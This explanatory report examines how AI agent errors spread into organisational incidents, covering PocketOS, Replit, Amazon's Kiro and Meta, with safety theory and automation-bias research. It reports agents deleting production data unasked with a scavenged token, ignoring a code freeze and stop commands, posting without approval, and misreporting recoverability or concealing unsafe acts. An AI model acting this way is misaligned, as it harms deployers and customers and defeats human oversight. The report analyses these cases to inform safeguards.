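# How One AI Agent's Failure Becomes an Incident for a Whole Organisation

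## What agents can do inside an organisation, and when an error becomes an incident

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools, for example to run commands, send messages or browse the web. Organisations use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers. Because an agent works directly on files, accounts and services, its mistakes can do damage before anyone has checked its work.

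When an agent deletes files by mistake, the damage is smaller if a copy survives. In late 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. Claude deleted a year of notes and the current syllabus, but Baude recovered the files from Dropbox, an online storage service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. A coding agent made the same kind of error at PocketOS, a rental management platform, but it deleted all the backups along with the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

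### The basic terms

The developer builds a model or agent, and the deployer uses it in its own operations. In the Chicago case, Anthropic was the developer and Baude was the deployer. Production means the live systems and data that an organisation and its customers depend on, as opposed to test copies. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system, and its scope is what it permits the holder to do. Under the rule of least privilege, a person or program gets only the permissions needed for its task.

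Blast radius is everything that one faulty action can damage, given the permissions and connections in place. The PocketOS backups were within the blast radius, but Baude's stored file versions were not.

Many companies rank incidents by severity level, which determines who gets called and how fast. Meta, for instance, assigned "Sev 1" to a two-hour exposure of sensitive data that followed an agent's inaccurate advice, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*. An organisation-level incident is a failure that demands a response from the organisation as a whole, such as from its executives, lawyers, customers or regulators. The size of the original mistake does not determine whether a failure counts as one.

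### How much an organisation lets an agent do

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop. The model plans a step, the software around it, called the harness, turns the plan into an action and returns the result, and the model plans again. The harness can contain approval checkpoints, where the loop stops until a person agrees.

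The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 mostly used agents in two ways. Internally, coding assistants, research agents and scheduling assistants produced work that staff or automatic tests could check. For customers, companies preferred tightly limited agents that extracted information from submitted documents or used a handbook to answer queries.

The deployer decides how far the loop runs without a person. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) sorts these decisions into five levels, according to how much accountability an organisation will accept. At level two the agent only makes suggestions, and people carry them out. At level three it acts, but people supervise it and can interrupt or reverse what it does. At level four nobody supervises the execution, and the organisation relies on goals and limits it set beforehand, even for irreversible actions. From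 level three, an error can therefore be an unwanted action rather than just bad advice, and at level four there is little chance of catching that action in progress.

Evidence from real failures supports this emphasis on the deployer's choices. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 publicly documented incidents and coded 242 of them as cases where the agent took the lead. It concluded that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how the deployer has set the agent up, as well as on the model. The same model can fail differently on the same task if it is set up differently. The sample includes only publicly documented failures, so it cannot show how common each kind is.

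*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that some practitioners fear agents that keep giving themselves new tasks with no clear human owner to shut them off. They worry more when a failing agent can change data rather than only read it, because the harm may be impossible to undo. One practitioner wanted a human check before any agent changed the settings on machinery.

### The stages of an incident

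An agent's error can pass through seven stages on its way to becoming an organisation's problem:

1. Faulty action: the agent deletes the wrong thing, gives a false answer or enters a system outside its task.
2. First effect: a file disappears, a customer reads the answer, a service stops.
3. Spread: the effect reaches other systems, people or organisations.
4. Detection: someone, or some monitoring tool, picks up the failure.
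5. Containment: people or automatic controls stop the failure from spreading further, which is a different job from repairing the damage.
6. Notification: the organisation tells the affected parties or the authorities.
7. Consequences: the organisation loses customers or money, faces regulators or courts, or changes how it works.

Escalation usually comes between detection and containment, when someone passes the warning to a person with the authority to stop the activity.

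Everyday obstacles can lead an agent to act unsafely. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) tested several agents, including OpenAI's Codex, on tasks with obstacles such as missing files, dead links and permission errors. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs, about 65%, the agent did something unsafe of medium or high severity, and half the time it did not report this to the user. Every run contained an obstacle, so 65% is not a failure rate for ordinary work. The missing reports are arguably the more worrying result for a deployer, who then finds out only if somebody notices the damage.

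Real incidents skip stages or go through them in a different order. When an agent deletes a whole database, the first effect may be the full damage, leaving no spread to contain. Detection can also come long after everything else. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents while it was still searching roughly 50 petabytes of data to find out what had happened, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. A person can also detect a failure without being able to contain it. Wang and colleagues include a case in which an agent built on the OpenClaw software kept deleting a Gmail inbox despite repeated commands to stop.

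### Four routes of spread

An error can spread through permissions and shared systems without human help. If one credential gives access to both the test copy and production, a mistake made in the test copy can affect production. If several systems share a database or storage volume, losing it affects all of them. The PocketOS deletion spread this way.

An error can also spread through people and other agents who act on what an agent says. The agent may need no dangerous permissions, only a reader who trusts it, as in the Meta exposure. Similarly, a support agent that signed itself "Sam" at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, told customers that a login fault was due to a company policy that did not exist. The answer came through the official support channel, so customers took it for the company's position. Wang and colleagues note public complaints and reports of cancelled subscriptions.

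Some errors affect other organisations. An agent with internet access can reach systems whose owners never agreed to deal with it and may not know it exists. Because the deployer cannot repair those systems and their owners cannot switch the agent off, notification is much more important than it is for a purely internal failure.

Publicity, by contrast, can grow after the technical damage has stopped, or when the damage was never large. Baude recovered every file, yet the post about the deletion drew over two million views, according to NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*. One incident can also spread by several routes. The false policy at Cursor spread first through customers who believed it and then through their complaints.

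### Why small faults combine: Perrow and Reason

Safety researchers were arguing about how small faults become large accidents decades before AI agents existed. Two of their theories are useful here.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1984) opens with the example of someone who is due at an interview. The coffee pot cracks, and the person then locks the car keys indoors. The neighbour's car has a failed generator and a strike has stopped the buses, so the person misses the interview. Each failure is trivial and had a backup. Perrow attributes the missed interview to the way the failures interacted rather than to any one of them.

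Two properties make a system prone to such accidents. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that there is no slack, so a change in one part alters the next before anyone can step in. Accidents in a system with both properties are "normal" in the sense that they are unavoidable, even if rare.

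Three Mile Island had both. Two cooling pumps stopped, and the emergency pumps started against valves left closed after maintenance two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that could have shown this. Then a relief valve stuck open, while its indicator showed only that the signal to close had been sent. All of this took thirteen seconds, according to Ohio University's *Book Review* of Perrow's work. Perrow argues in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* that operators could have handled any of the four failures separately.

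The main objection comes from research on high-reliability organisations, which do hazardous work with few serious failures. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) draws on time the researchers spent aboard US Navy aircraft carriers. Flight operations looked complex and tightly coupled, and almost the whole crew changed about every forty months, yet the ships performed very well. The researchers largely credited constant training and the way authority worked on deck. Even the lowest-ranking sailor had a duty to suspend flights on seeing a danger, without asking a superior, and faced no penalty for being wrong.

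Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that the carriers refute Perrow, because in peacetime a carrier can delay or divert aircraft, which gives its operations slack. But they also find Perrow too pessimistic, because he treats redundancy, which adds complexity, as the engineer's only remedy. Designers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling.

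That last point matters most for agents, because a deployer can choose much of the coupling. It can require approval before a deletion, or keep backups under a credential that the agent does not hold. Not every agent incident is a normal accident. Perrow separates accidents that arise from interactions from the far more common accidents caused by a preventable component failure. Losing a database and its backups together stops a business for reasons that don't involve hidden interactions.

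The psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compares an organisation's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a page from the US healthcare quality agency AHRQ, gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. For that to happen, the error has to get past the labelling of the scans, the marking of the site when surgeon and patient first meet, and a further check of the mark and the records in the operating room.

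The holes have two causes. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects on the defences are usually short-lived. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers build in, often long beforehand, such as an alarm nobody trusts or a procedure nobody can follow. An agent's wrong command fits the description of an active failure, while an overbroad credential or an untested backup is a latent condition. Reason observes that active failures are hard to foresee in detail, but an organisation can find and fix latent conditions in advance. For example, a deployer can list what an agent's credentials give it access to, even though it cannot list every mistake the agent might make.

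### How an agent's error differs from an employee's

The most obvious difference is speed. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can spread through a system of agents faster than a person can intervene, and that oversight that relies on people escalating problems at human speed becomes overloaded. A sailor's authority to stop flights on a carrier deck is useful because the sailor can see the danger in time to act, but a deletion that takes nine seconds leaves no time for that.

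When a company runs many instances of one agent, a flaw in their shared design can appear in all of them at once. Wang and colleagues cite Lovable, a service whose agent builds apps for its users. The agent wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked, and the fault ended up unnoticed in more than 170 apps. People also make similar mistakes in the same circumstances, as Reason points out, but 170 programmers would probably not all have written the same faulty check.

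An agent also often works with permissions granted to someone else. Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access. According to Wang and colleagues, it bypassed the two-person sign-off that Amazon required for production changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The access had been granted based on what the engineer needed, rather than what an agent needed to fix one bug.

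Finally, an agent has no career to protect and no conscience a manager can appeal to. Claude told Baude "You're right to be angry", but this apology gives an employer none of the assurance that an employee's might. Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and liability do not deter agents. A manager can instead change the agent's instructions, narrow its permissions or replace the model.

Much of ordinary management still applies to agents. Organisations have long coped with fallible people by limiting each role's access, stopping any one person from both starting and approving an important action, keeping records and checking suppliers. Reid and colleagues recommend extending these practices to agents.

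It can be hard for outsiders to tell an AI agent's error from a human one. In October 2026, the finished edit of a Swedish reality series, *The Challenge*, was lost weeks before its premiere. Newspaper sources blamed an AI agent that the production company, Mastiff, had let onto its server, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*. The broadcaster, TV4, later blamed the "human factor" at Mastiff, not AI, according to The Insider's Russian-language report, *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. Both accounts agree that the edit was lost and the backup failed. The raw footage survived, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027 so the producers could re-edit the season.

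## Spread through permissions and shared systems

A mistake in a test copy is supposed to stay there. When one command reaches a whole company instead, the sequence tends to look like this:

1. The agent meets an obstacle, such as a failed login, and looks for a way past it.
2. It finds or inherits a credential that permits more than its task needs.
3. It uses that credential on something that the test copy and production share, such as a database or a storage volume.
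4. The system carries out the command immediately, without asking for confirmation or offering an undo.

The agent's behaviour matters most in the early steps. The later steps depend mostly on what Reason calls latent conditions, such as how people set up the storage and which actions they made reversible.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS went through all four steps on Friday 24 April 2026. Its customers, mostly car-rental firms, use its software for bookings, payments and vehicle records. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company, and used Cursor's coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

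The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the service, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

For this, the agent needed a token that Railway's programming interface (API) would accept. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it also permitted every other operation on the account, including deleting volumes. The agent sent one deletion request. The API did not require confirmation, and the production database was gone nine seconds later.

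Railway's documentation suggests why a command meant for staging hit production. *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, as it stood ten days before the deletion, distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is the volume as it exists in one environment, such as staging or production. The delete command applies to the volume and all its data. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is consistent with the documentation, but it is weaker evidence than a log of what the agent did.

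The backups seemed to be gone too. Railway kept them on the same volume and warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived at car-rental offices to pick up vehicles, but the firms had no record of them because every booking and new customer from the previous three months was missing. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and payment records from Stripe, a payment processor. Some of PocketOS's own newer clients were also missing from the restored database, though Stripe was still billing them. Most of the people affected had probably never heard of Cursor or Railway.

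### How the data came back

When Crane published his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. The common description of a 30-hour outage seems to come from this post, but PocketOS was already running again by then on the old backup, with large gaps, so the service was completely down for less than 30 hours. The firms were without their recent bookings for longer, until the missing records came back on Sunday.

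Railway restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), so early reports that three months of data were lost were wrong. Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails, and the agent's command had not reached them. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Mahmoud Abdelwahab on Railway's behalf, explains that the command had made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's interface.

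The restoration took about 30 minutes from the time Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got in touch, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. The car-rental firms had spent most of the weekend waiting for it. The copies existed all along, but Crane did not know about them, and nobody he had reached at Railway could tell him whether they would help.

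PocketOS was also lucky that the agent deleted a whole volume, because Railway keeps a snapshot for that kind of event. If the agent had emptied the database and left the volume in place, the loss might have been permanent. In a later thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data inside a database asked for the same recovery and was told that the two cases were very different.

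### What each party contributed

Four companies contributed to the PocketOS deletion. Anthropic made the model, Cursor made the coding tool, Railway was the host, and PocketOS was the customer.

The model chose a destructive fix for a small problem, looked for a credential nobody had given it for the task, and did not check what the volume contained. Crane stresses that PocketOS was using Anthropic's flagship model, not a cheaper one, so a low-budget setup does not explain the error.

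Cursor's software let the model read files outside its task and send requests over the internet. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that can stop commands from altering or destroying production environments, but they did not stop this deletion, possibly because the agent sent an ordinary web request to an outside company, which may have been hard to recognise as destructive. Crane published the deletion request and the agent's explanation but not the whole session, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data was recovered. It is therefore hard to say how much of the failure was due to the model and how much to Cursor's software.

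Railway's part is better documented. People normally deleted volumes through the website, which gave them 48 hours to change their minds. Deletion through the API, the route that suited software, was immediate. A reply in sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, confirms that this difference existed before the incident.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource, and that every token was therefore all-powerful. This is partly mistaken, because Railway's *Public API Reference*, as it stood in January 2026, describes project tokens that work in only one environment. Abdelwahab says the right scope existed, but concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way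 to create a token gave it too much access.

A narrower token might not have saved the database, though. PocketOS wanted the token to manage web domains, presumably those of its live service, so it would probably have chosen one for the production environment. Railway's reference describes no token that can manage domains but cannot delete storage, which supports Crane's complaint on this point.

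PocketOS kept a powerful token in a file its agent could read and had no recent backup outside Railway. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. Railway had documented that the deletion would be permanent and what would happen to the backups, but a small company can easily miss such a warning until it needs the backup.

Any one of four changes could have prevented the deletion or made it much less serious. The model could have stopped for Crane's approval, Cursor could have blocked the request, Railway could have delayed the deletion, or PocketOS could have kept a copy of the previous day's data elsewhere. A delay on deletions is more dependable than the model's restraint because it works the same way each time, whereas the model has to avoid destructive actions in every session, whatever obstacle it meets.

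### Instructions and enforced limits

PocketOS had given its agent rules that prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing".

An instruction is text that makes some actions less likely, but the model still has to follow it each time. An enforced limit is part of the software or permissions outside the model, and it blocks or delays an action whatever the model tries to do. A rule is only an instruction if the agent can attempt the forbidden action and have it go through.

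This difference was central to a well-known case from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an app on Replit. Replit's agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr.

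Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. In a company with ordinary release controls, a manager can enforce a freeze by withdrawing people's permission to publish changes, but Lemkin could only tell the agent about it. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters and says the agent kept making unauthorised changes during the freeze. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin wrote two days after the deletion became public that there was no way to enforce a freeze in apps like Replit, and the agent broke another freeze seconds later.

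Besides the freeze, the database setup was a problem. Replit gave each app a single database for both testing and live use, but Lemkin had assumed there were two. When the agent's queries returned empty results, it ran destructive commands on the only copy in use. Its normal working access already included the live data, so it did not need to find a stray credential.

The agent then told Lemkin that Replit could not roll the database back. Lemkin tried it anyway and recovered the data. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that he should have challenged the agent's answer. If he had believed it, the data could have been lost permanently. This account comes largely from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data and called this unacceptable.

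Masad's main remedy was to separate the development database from the live one, "to prevent this categorically", Tom's Hardware reported. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to the development database automatically, so changes made there do not directly alter live data. An agent can still ignore a warning in capitals, but a mistaken deletion should now affect test data.

Enforced limits also have gaps. SaaStr points out that separate databases protect the data but do not enforce a freeze on the code. Masad also promised a planning-only mode, in which the agent can discuss changes without making them, but this works only if the software reliably blocks changes. Cursor already had such a mode. In December 2025, according to Crane, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in it after an agent deleted files and kept running commands despite an order to stop. Railway enforced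 its 48-hour delay only for deletions made through the website. A deployer has to check every route to an action, since an agent may take one that people rarely use.

### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

Amazon's Cost Explorer went offline in mainland China for about 13 hours in mid-December 2025. The service shows customers what they are spending on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. There is disagreement about whether an AI agent caused the outage.

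Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro make changes to the system, and that Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment" (*Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*). Employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers normally would have needed a second person's approval, but in this case they did not.

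Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event was extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions and prompting no customer inquiries. It told the Financial Times that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, and that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. It also said that AI's involvement was a coincidence, because any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

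The two accounts have a lot in common. Amazon's reply does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the Financial Times reports the permissions problem as well. The disagreement is mostly over which of these facts deserves to be called the cause. A few details would help to settle it:

- What the engineer asked for. If the request was to rebuild the environment, Kiro carried out a person's bad decision. If the request was for a small repair, the deletion was Kiro's choice.
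- Whether anyone approved the deletion. An engineer who saw the plan and agreed to it was a working check that failed. If a setting let Kiro go ahead without asking, no person ever decided to delete anything.
- Whether the access was wrong for the engineer too. If nobody should have been able to make this change alone, Amazon is describing an ordinary misconfiguration. If Amazon was happy for the engineer to have the access, and the trouble began when Kiro inherited it, then AI was hardly a coincidence.

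Amazon's internal postmortem probably answers all three questions. Without it, Wang and colleagues' claim that Kiro "bypassed" the two-person sign-off goes further than the Financial Times, which reports only that the engineers did not need the sign-off.

Nobody suggests that the incident came close to the 15-hour AWS outage of October 2025, which took many companies' apps and websites offline. The Financial Times also reported an earlier disruption involving another Amazon coding assistant, Q Developer. One senior AWS employee described the two outages as "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon told the newspaper that the Q Developer disruption had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

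After the December incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. This is a sensible fix whichever explanation of the incident is correct, because a second person can catch an engineer's mistake as well as an agent's.

### Amazon's retail outages in March 2026

A few weeks later, in early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. According to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), more than 22,000 users reported trouble to Downdetector, a site that tracks outages. Amazon attributed the failure to a software deployment. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the outage was one of four high-severity incidents on the retail site in a single week.

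Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shop's technical foundations, used the weekly operations meeting on 10 March to examine the outages. He asked staff to attend, which is normally optional. The briefing note described a "trend of incidents" over recent months with a "high blast radius", and named "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The note also listed new uses of generative AI for which the company had not yet fully established safeguards. Roytburg adds that someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen both versions.

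Amazon disputed much of the coverage. It said that the outages were unrelated, that only one involved AI tools, and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon did not say which outage this was, so there is no good basis for blaming the six-hour failure on AI.

The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would afterwards need a more senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing any such rule. Roytburg, citing documents obtained by CNBC, reports that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" to slow down changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

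The briefing note is better evidence of what worried Amazon's managers than of what caused the outages. It carries some weight because it was an internal document written for engineers who knew the systems. But the trend could have other causes. Amazon had cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January, and engineers had told the Financial Times that the cuts left them with more urgent incidents each day, a claim Amazon also disputes. If AI use was rising while the number of engineers was falling, a count of outages cannot separate the two effects.

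Even on Amazon's account, the wiki incident was a small error with too much reach. The company wrote that its systems let a user error "have broader impact than it should have". The AI tool needed no access to production because the engineer who took its advice already had it. Corey Quinn, an independent commentator on AWS, argues in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) that this account is a poor defence of the technology. In his view, an AI tool gave bad advice based on stale documentation, and too few safeguards stood between one misinformed person and the live shop. Quinn also says he does not consider AI coding tools uniquely dangerous, or Amazon's outages unusual for a large company.

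### Could a person have done the same?

Amazon's argument that a person could have caused the same damage deserves to be taken seriously, and an accident at Railway is a good test of it. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer reported a very similar accident in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). A database would not start because two volumes were attached at the same place. The customer deleted one of them through the API to clear the conflict, but it was the wrong one and contained the production data.

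The customer used the same deletion command as the PocketOS agent and got the same result, though the post does not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the website. The thread ends without any sign that the customer got the data back.

The access-control explanation shows why the damage was so large: the command worked immediately, on live data, for anyone with the right token. It also points to repairs that work whether a person or an agent makes the mistake. A company that had fixed its tokens, backups and deletion rules to guard against careless people would have been much safer when it began using agents.

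It doesn't explain as well why the command was sent. The customer in April had a problem with two volumes and meant to delete one of them. Deleting one was a reasonable step, but the customer picked the wrong one. At PocketOS, the agent had a credential problem and tried to solve it by deleting storage that nobody had mentioned, using a token from an unrelated file. An engineer could do that, but most would probably ask a colleague for the right credential first.

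Abdelwahab similarly argues that a person who runs a command generally knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. Abdelwahab adds that people who realise they have made a mistake tend to stop and ask for help, whereas agents often keep going and can make things worse. Railway has an obvious interest in stressing the agent's role, and Abdelwahab offers no figures, but the description matches what happened at PocketOS and, in part, at Replit.

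An agent can also do damage with credentials nobody meant it to use. People mostly use the access they know they have, so an old token in a forgotten file may sit there for years without causing an accident. An agent that meets an obstacle can search the files within its reach for a way around it, and may find the token. In practice, its permissions include every credential it can read, so a deployer who checks only the access formally granted to the agent will underestimate how much damage it could do.

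Many workplace safeguards also assume that people will follow a clear order, as employees usually do when a manager announces a code freeze by email. Lemkin's freeze relied entirely on the order being followed. Crane reached a similar view after the deletion, telling Leib that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop".

The expected damage from mistakes is roughly the number of harmful commands multiplied by the average damage each one does. Access controls largely determine the damage per command, while the agent's choices and the amount of work a company gives it affect the number of harmful commands. Amazon correctly points out that any tool or manual action could have caused the same failure, but a deployer cannot infer from this how often to expect it.

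Amazon also told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but neither the newspaper's report nor Amazon's own post gives any numbers. A fair comparison would give engineers and agents the same tasks, obstacles and credentials, and count the harmful commands per task. Incident reports cannot replace this comparison because they record only the failures.

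In the meantime, a deployer should not simply give an agent the same access as an engineer. Broad permissions may be acceptable for the engineer because the company also relies on the engineer to ask before deleting things.

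## Spread through people and agents who act on what an agent says

An agent that cannot change anything itself can still cause damage if someone acts on what it says. That may be a colleague with access to production, another agent, or a customer who expects the company to keep its word. Tightening the agent's permissions doesn't prevent this, because whoever follows the advice uses their own access. One of Amazon's retail outages began when an engineer trusted an AI tool's interpretation of an old wiki. A better-documented case happened at Meta in March 2026.

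### The data exposure at Meta

A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw internal messages and the incident report. Only the engineer was supposed to see the answer, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026).

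The agent's advice was wrong, but an employee followed it. This was apparently the employee who had asked the question, judging by ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. For almost two hours, Meta staff could then open company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta ranked the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level. The company said that nobody had misused user data and that it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*.

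Meta's defence resembles Amazon's. Its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the agent took no technical action beyond posting an answer, which a human could also have done. Clayton said the exposure would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had known better or made other checks. Clayton also said the employee knew the answer came from a bot, as shown by a footer identifying it as automated and by the employee's own reply on the thread.

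This describes the last step fairly but omits the one before. Posting the answer was itself an action, and nobody had approved it. If the agent had shown its answer only to the engineer, the engineer would have read it before anyone acted on it, and might have tested the advice or pasted it into the forum unchanged. The Verge notes that it is unclear whether the engineer meant to post the answer anyway.

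The footer was a weak safeguard because it only showed who had written the answer, which does little to help a reader decide whether the answer is right. People ask technical questions on a forum because they don't know the answer, so they often find it hard to recognise a wrong one. How much checking would have been enough depends on what the advice was, which Clayton's statement leaves out.

The OECD entry on the case calls the agent "rogue", as did several headlines. The word fits the agent's unapproved post better than the data exposure, which required a person to follow the agent's advice. The AI Incident Database's *Meta Internal AI Agent Reportedly Gave Advice That Allegedly Exposed Sensitive Data* (2026) is more precise because it describes the two events separately.

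To foresee this incident, Meta would have needed to know who read the agent's posts and what those readers could change. One employee's change could open sensitive data to other staff, and peer review like that introduced by Amazon after the Kiro outage could have caught this mistake too.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. People make a commission error when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, as may have happened at Meta. They make an omission error when they fail to act because the system did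 not prompt them. For example, someone who relies on an agent to report problems may assume there are none when it reports nothing.

Some of the clearest measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

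| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The same people did well on the other images, so lack of skill is not a good explanation for these errors.

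These percentages should not be applied to offices. The system was simulated, and its suggestions were wrong for 30% of the later images, which is a high error rate for a product that a hospital would use. A radiologist with a single image also has few ways to test a suggestion, whereas an engineer can often try a change on a test copy first. The same order of events probably does occur in offices, where people who have seen an agent be right ten times in a row come to trust it enough to act on a wrong eleventh answer.

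*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without AI. It also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Asking the system to explain its advice does not reliably help and sometimes makes people trust a wrong answer more, so having agents show their reasoning may not solve the problem for companies.

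*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that found evidence against the idea that doctors simply copy what a chatbot gives them. The trial compared the notes of doctors whose patients had used a chatbot called PreA with the notes of doctors who worked without it. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the notes did not differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment. But the comparison pools the chatbot's good and bad assessments, so it cannot show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong. The doctors also examined the patients themselves, which put them in a much better position to judge the chatbot's assessments than someone who has only an agent's answer.

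### How one agent's statement becomes another's premise

A language model works from the text it is given, which can include instructions, messages from other agents and notes its software has looked up. A false note can look just like a true one. Suppose a support agent writes in a ticket that a refund has gone through when it hasn't. A billing agent reads the ticket and closes the case, and a reporting agent counts the case as resolved. Anyone who investigates later will find three records that agree, but only because the support agent's mistake was carried into the other two.

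A shared memory is a store that several agents can search and write to. A false note in it can mislead agents that start work weeks later, whereas a false message may disappear when a task ends.

The note may have been true at first. When a company changes a rule, some memory systems keep the old version and mark it as revoked, so that people can later check which rule applied when. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five such systems and found that none reliably kept revoked rules away from agents. The software usually gives the agent only the text of each note, without its date or status, so the agent sees two contradictory rules and cannot tell which is in force.

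In two of the systems, one with its normal filter off, the search returned the old rule every time and ranked it above the new one. The researchers think wording is part of the reason. Old rules tended to sound more absolute ("must be blocked") than their replacements ("are monitored"), and the search favoured the more absolute phrasing.

### How far errors travel between agents

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how far one false statement spreads through a team of agents. In each of six common frameworks for building such teams, they gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about a move to a new data source. They then counted how many agents relied on the notice in their work, leaving out any that mentioned it only to reject it.

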